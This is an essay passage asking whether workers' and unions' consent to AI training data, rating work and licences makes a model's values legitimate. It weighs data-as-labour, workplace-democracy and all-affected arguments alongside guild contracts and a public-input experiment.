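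All these terms would be weaker if they covered only human ratings, because a developer that disliked a union's rule on disagreement could collect fewer of them and have an AI model make more of the comparisons. To prevent this, the union would need the contract to cover the principles the AI judge applies and any use of members' past ratings to train it.

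## Does workers' consent make a model's values legitimate?

A union contract could change how a model answers even if the union had no right to make that choice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, from legitimacy, which concerns the right to set those objectives. Social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak, but still faced a crisis when the public asked why a few companies should write the rules.

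Abiri treats power as legitimate if the people subject to it widely regard it as rightful. But they can be wrong. A developer might persuade its users that an elected council of workers had approved its chatbot when no such council existed. The users would accept the chatbot's values even though nobody had the right to set them. Workers' consent is supposed to supply that right as well as the belief in it.

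### The argument for yes

Someone who thinks consent helps could argue as follows:

1. A model's values come partly from workers' writing, performances and ratings.
2. People whose work goes into a product have a claim over how others make and use it.
3. A democratic union can exercise that claim for its members.
4. When the union freely agrees to the use, the developer gains a permission it previously lacked.
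5. The model's values are therefore more legitimate than they would have been without the agreement.

The conclusion is modest, since it doesn't say that consent is enough, or that a model trained without it has no legitimacy at all.

Experiments support the first premise fairly well for raters but much less well for published work. The third premise applies only where a union exists and has bargained over AI. In a European survey of service-sector unions, 20% reported a collective agreement that addressed AI and 42% were in talks, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

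The second premise is the most doubtful. A carpenter who helps build a courtroom has no say over the verdicts. Supporters of the argument need to explain why contributors to a model are different, and they can draw on two bodies of writing.

### Data as labour

Technology companies have usually treated user data as something they create by observing people. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating it at least partly as the users' work. Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, developed the idea with the legal scholar Eric Posner in their book *Radical Markets* (2018), which compares unpaid data work to housework that societies long took for granted.

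Their main concern is bargaining power. *Should we treat data as labor?*, a short Brookings Institution article by Lanier and Weyl, describes the largest platforms as monopsonists, the buyers' equivalent of monopolists. A monopsonist pays less than a competitive buyer would and buys less than would be best for society. One person who withholds data can't change this, because the company has millions of other suppliers. The original paper's answer, quoted in Social Europe's *Can data-labour unions break the monopoly capture of data?*, is that a union controlling access to its members' data "could credibly call a powerful strike". Lanier and Weyl add that the union could certify the quality of the data.

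The proposal is easier to accept for AI training than for the activities it first covered. Writing a novel or grading 500 chatbot answers is obviously work, so calling it labour needs less defence than it does for tagging a friend in a photograph or skipping a song. Kyi and colleagues connect creators' claims to John Locke, the 17th-century philosopher who held that people are entitled to the fruits of their labour.

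But this reasoning mostly supports a claim to payment. A car assembler is entitled to wages, and a union can raise them, but neither gives the assembler a right to decide how fast the car should go. If contributors to a model are owed money, a developer could pay them well and still write the model's values alone.

### Workplace democracy

The second body of writing concerns control. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that American employers hold arbitrary, unaccountable power over their staff, of a kind most people would reject from a state. Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, summarises her four remedies: a realistic chance to leave, clear legal limits on managers' power, constitutional rights at work, or a voice in running the firm. Anderson prefers the last, because the others would restrain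 employers without making them answer to workers. Her book concludes that workers need "some kind of institutionalized voice at work" (quoted by the education site Philosophy Break).

Ferreras (2023) goes further in *Democratizing the Corporation*, where she considers a firm a political body with two kinds of investor, those who put in capital and those who put in labour. At present only the first group governs. She proposes a chamber for each group, like the two houses of some parliaments, with major decisions needing a majority in both.

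González-Ricoy gives this argument by analogy a qualified defence in *Firms, States, and Democracy*. If democracy is justified in a state, the same reasons should justify it in a firm, unless the two differ in some relevant way. The objection people often raise, that employees lack the expertise to run a company, also applies to voters, most of whom couldn't run a finance ministry. A better objection is that employees can change jobs more easily than citizens can change countries. How much this matters depends on the job market, and a rater in Nairobi who loses access to one platform may have few others.

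Ferreras's reasoning covers fewer people than the data-as-labour proposal does. She argues that workers have a right to govern a firm because its rules govern them, whereas customers and neighbours are only affected by what it does. Google's contractors direct raters' work all day, and Meta told its engineers which unit to join. An AI developer doesn't govern a novelist whose book it has copied, so the novelist might have a claim to payment or a right to refuse, but not a seat in the workers' chamber.

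For raters, though, the reasoning applies directly to a model's values. When a rating guide requires them to mark down any answer that takes a side on assisted dying, that rule governs their work and also determines how the chatbot will answer. If workers should have a voice in the rules they work under, raters should have one in the guide. This seems the best version of the argument that workers' consent makes a model's values legitimate, since it doesn't depend on anybody owning a share of the model. It supports a voice in the guide but not sole control of it, because the answers will also affect millions of users.

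### The case that no permission is needed

Many developers and some legal scholars reject the second premise. People have always learned from published work without asking. A medical student may read every textbook in the library and then charge patients for applying that knowledge, without owing the textbooks' authors anything. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for everyone to use. Hutiri and colleagues note that developers argue training is a fair use of published work and serves the public interest.

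This view is particularly strong for values. If a novel persuades a reader to oppose the death penalty, the novelist gains no right over how that reader votes. A moral outlook is among the things in a book least like private property. So even if an author can object to the copying, it is hard to see why the author should control the values a model learns from the copy.

Each contribution is also tiny. A 130,000-token novel is about one part in 115 million of a 15-trillion-token training set. If a developer set aside $1 billion for writers and divided it in proportion to length, the novel would earn $8.67. Getting permission for each work could easily cost more than that.

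A consent requirement might also make models worse. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that creators' resistance to scraping leaves developers with less varied and lower-quality material. Obeying every refusal would also increase the share of partisan news in the training data. People who rely on a model for medical advice have an interest in what it was trained on, but they have no say when a publisher refuses.

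The comparison with a student is weakest on scale, because one model, unlike one student, can write for millions of customers at once and compete with the people it learned from. Judge Chhabria relied on a similar point about market dilution in the Meta case. The small size of each contribution is a poor reason to ignore contributors as a group, just as the small weight of each vote is a poor reason to deny voters a say in a national election. But it does suggest that each contributor should have a small part in a collective decision rather than a personal veto over the whole model.

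A better reason to doubt vetoes is that they could narrow the training data. A law could avoid this by letting developers train on everything while requiring them to pay into a common fund. That would address most of the data-as-labour argument, though workers would be compensated instead of being asked for consent.

Being allowed to use work without permission does not by itself give a developer the right to chothe model's values. Someone still decides which answers to reward in post-training. A company could be right about fair use and still have no more authority than anyone else to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

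### Why everyone affected may have a better claim

Another rival view is that legitimacy does require consent, but from the people a model affects. It rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. On this view, screenwriters don't gain a say in a chatbot's values by supplying its training data, any more than a paper manufacturer gains a say in the laws printed on its paper.

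*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for this view. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove that one set is correct. A developer that imposes its own values therefore can't justify them by saying they are true. If everyone affected takes part in choosing the values, the choice has a political justification instead.

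They think the most promising reason for a democratic approach is to avoid illegitimate coercion. Their example is a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. A customer who can switch to another assistant or go to the shop hasn't been coerced, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers. But if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the developer is imposing its values. Competition could therefore remove much of the need for a vote, but only if the alternatives differ, and the leading models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave very similar answers.

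Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, describes the same difficulty between countries. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, it could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised its decisions. A Hollywood guild that helped set a chatbot's values would be in a similar position, because a user in Manila could not vote out the guild's leaders as its members could.

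Abiri would add that even fair private arrangements can't supply public authority. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, works like a court, reviewing the company's decisions on posts and giving reasons. This can make Meta apply its rules more fairly, but it doesn't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Abiri wants rules to be set by institutions the public already recognises, with reasons ordinary people can understand and a real chance to challenge decisions. A union contract is also a private arrangement, so it has much the same limit as the Oversight Board.

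The all-affected principle also has problems. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that, if taken literally, it gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, because we can't know whom a decision will affect until we have made it. Steingrüber and Baum add that some of those affected may reject the rules any democratic procedure needs, such as one person one vote, and that what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a model. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

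Workers can also answer by appealing to the principle itself. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A translator who may lose her living to a model has more at stake in some decisions about it than a tourist who uses it to read a menu. Translators would therefore get more power over whether a developer can train on their translations and over what happens to their jobs, but not over what the model says about assisted dying, where they have no more at stake than anyone else.

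### Participation, process, results and representation

Consent can improve one part of legitimacy without changing others. Scharpf distinguishes "input" legitimacy, which comes from participation, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from results. A decision has input legitimacy if it comes from the preferences of the people it binds, and output legitimacy if it serves their common interest. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output. A good process is effective, open and accountable, and includes the groups that want to be heard.

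These three parts don't substitute for one another equally well. Schmidt suggests that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and that strong participation can partly make up for bad results. The public is unlikely to overlook bad results or minimal participation because the process was good, but a corrupt or biased process can discredit the other two parts. Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments, which can force people to obey. An AI company usually can't, so it may need less legitimacy than a government, though it will probably need more as its model becomes harder to avoid.

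Participation often works through representatives, and people mean different things by "representative". In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings. A representative may be authorised to act for a group, be accountable to it afterwards, resemble it, or symbolise it. Pitkin thought none of these was sufficient and that representatives must act in people's interests while remaining responsive to them.

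A guild's members authorise its negotiators and can hold them to account at the next election, but a model's users can do neither. A demographically balanced panel of raters resembles the public, but the public didn't choose the panel and can't remove it. Adding older people to a panel that has too few would make it resemble the public more closely without giving the public any more control.

### Permission is not endorsement

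An author who lets a developer train on a cookbook hasn't approved the model's views on immigration. The author probably doesn't know what those views will be, and the developer may change them in post-training after the licence is signed. Hutiri and colleagues stress that agreeing to training gives rights holders no direct control over how, where or for how long anyone uses the model. Premise 4 may be true, because the developer has gained permission, but that permission only covers using the work.

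The best reply is that a contract could also set conditions on the model's principles and uses. SAG-AFTRA has a veto over advertisers' use of commercials for AI training. A union with such a veto could refuse consent until it had seen the model's written principles, and could withdraw permission for future versions if those principles changed. Hutiri and colleagues propose software that would check each request to a model against the rights holder's conditions. A songwriter, for example, might allow classroom use but forbid political advertisements.

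Both ideas would bring permission closer to endorsement, but neither describes a training agreement that a union has signed. Conditions on particular uses also work better for a recognisable song or voice than for values, which no single work determines. The objection therefore defeats the argument as it applies to existing training licences. It has less force against a future contract that gave raters a say over their instructions, because the raters would then be consenting to a statement of the model's values.

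### A notice clause and the right to refuse

Kyi and colleagues define consent to training as free, informed and given by the person whose work the company uses. The 2026 Hollywood clauses on training licences meet little of that definition, because neither the union nor the writer can refuse.

Ratifying the writers' contract was different from agreeing to the training, though a defender could argue that members consented by ratifying it. People often agree to a procedure without approving each decision that follows, as when members of a club let its committee choose the menu. But the contract didn't give studios permission to license scripts, a right they already claimed as copyright owners. Members who voted yes accepted a new duty of notice.

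Notice still gives the guild information it can use later. In Schmidt's terms, it adds throughput legitimacy but hardly any input legitimacy.

### Consent under threat of dismissal

Many workers agree because they can't afford to refuse. In her preface to Cetty's paper, Anderson argues that most employees never negotiate their terms and just accept what their employer imposes. Cetty adds that we can't assume workers are satisfied just because they haven't quit. Anderson's critics reply that people often enter unequal relationships willingly, as when they join a church, and that workers may accept a bossy employer in return for higher pay. Cetty answers that few people depend on a church for their living, and that many workers lack the bargaining power to make such a trade-off.

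One test of free consent is whether refusing would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be. An author who turned down HarperCollins's training licence kept the book and its royalties, so the licence was an offer. An employee who must accept recording or lose their job faces a threat. The case is harder when an author hears that a developer will train on the book anyway and that the only choice is whether to be paid. This is close to extortion if the developer needs permission, but the payment is a gift if it doesn't. Whether the author's consent is free therefore depends partly on whether training requires permission, which is disputed.

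Collective bargaining is the usual remedy for an individual worker's weak position, and the best one here. An employer can easily dismiss one person who objects to being recorded, but can't easily dismiss a whole department. A union can also ask for terms that protect individuals who refuse, such as a rule that managers never learn who declined.

But unions give in to pressure too, as the writers' guild did in 2026 when its health fund needed money. The guild's signature is therefore weak evidence of what writers think of AI training, even though the pressure wasn't coercion in the ordinary sense, since both sides in a negotiation have needs.

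### Dissenters and outsiders

Scharpf thinks majority rule is harder to justify than people often assume. He traces the simple justification for individual consent to a maxim of Roman law that someone who has agreed to a thing can't complain of being wronged by it. But an outvoted minority hasn't agreed, so majority rule can bind them fairly only if the majority takes their welfare into account, which requires a sense of common identity.

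Unions probably meet this condition better than the worldwide users of a chatbot. Members work in the same industry and may need each other in the next strike, and American law requires the union to represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly. Still, when few members vote on a contract, it can be unclear how many support it. Disagreement over values also differs from disagreement over pay. An actor who wanted a bigger pay rise can live with a smaller one, but an actor who thinks AI training is morally wrong may not accept money as compensation.

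A union could protect dissenters by setting minimum terms and leaving the final decision to each member, as the actors' agreements already do for digital replicas. For training licences, the studio could leave out the scripts of writers who objected. This would be awkward if one of a script's five writers refused, but the contract could say that one refusal was enough to exclude it.

None of this helps outsiders. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities, and a union's majority may not even be a majority of the public. The best reply is that the argument never depended on unions speaking for everyone. If 10,000 writers consent, the developer has treated 10,000 people better than before, whatever it owes to others. That is correct, but it means the agreement makes the use of those writers' work more legitimate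 and hardly affects the developer's right to set values for the model's users.

### Fair procedures and skewed models

Even if every worker whose work trains a model consents freely and with full information, the model could still turn out badly. The workers who agree may differ from those who refuse, or a fair vote may favour bad rules. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms.

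A supporter of consent can accept this, since legitimacy doesn't depend on whether the values are good. Besides, training without consent isn't a neutral alternative. *Position* notes that a model "aligned" to people's preferences follows whichever preferences the developer happened to sample with its rating budget.

This reply has limits, because democracies don't let a fair vote justify everything. Courts and individual rights protect people from the majority, and Scharpf counts these among the safeguards legitimate government needs. If a union agreement produced a model biased against disabled users, the agreement wouldn't make the bias acceptable. Developers would need to test for such effects and correct them, even if a union objected that the correction changed what its members had agreed to.

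### A notice clause, an opt-in licence and a public-input project

The table shows how these distinctions apply to the writers' 2026 notice clause, HarperCollins's licence and the 2023 experiment in which members of the public wrote rules for an Anthropic model.

| Example | Participation | Process | Results | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA notice clause | Members voted on the whole contract, not on any licence | Notice to the guild and a meeting on request | No known effect on a model's values | Elected leaders act for members only |
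| HarperCollins licence | Each author accepted or refused | Stated fee and three-year term, but no role in setting the model's rules | No published comparison of models with and without the books | Authors spoke for themselves |
| Public-input experiment | 1,002 Americans proposed rules and voted on them | Published method, but researchers and the company made the final choices | Less social bias in the test model; no change in political leaning | A sample that resembled the public in some respects, which nobody elected |

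Under the notice clause, workers have a union that can keep records, ask questions and threaten to strike in 2030. But the clause doesn't give them the right to refuse, and it has nothing to do with a model's values.

HarperCollins's licence comes closest to real consent, because authors knew the price and could decline without losing anything they already had. By contrast, *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found that only seven of 24 major data deals paid the people who had created the material. But agreeing to the HarperCollins licence gave an author no influence over the model's values beyond whatever the model learned from the book.

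The public-input experiment was the only one of the three to ask people about values. Its participants were also closer than either group of writers to the people a model affects, although all were American. They could not require the company to act on their answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* observes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully built the results of its public deliberations into its models.

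A union could provide the enforcement that these projects lack. Raters might bargain for a clause requiring the developer to put its written principles before a randomly chosen public panel each year, and either adopt the panel's changes or publish its reasons for refusing. If the developer ignored the panel, an arbitrator could order it to comply. The public would have a say over the values, and the union would only have to enforce the clause. American employers could probably refuse to discuss such a clause, so the raters would have to persuade a developer to agree to it.
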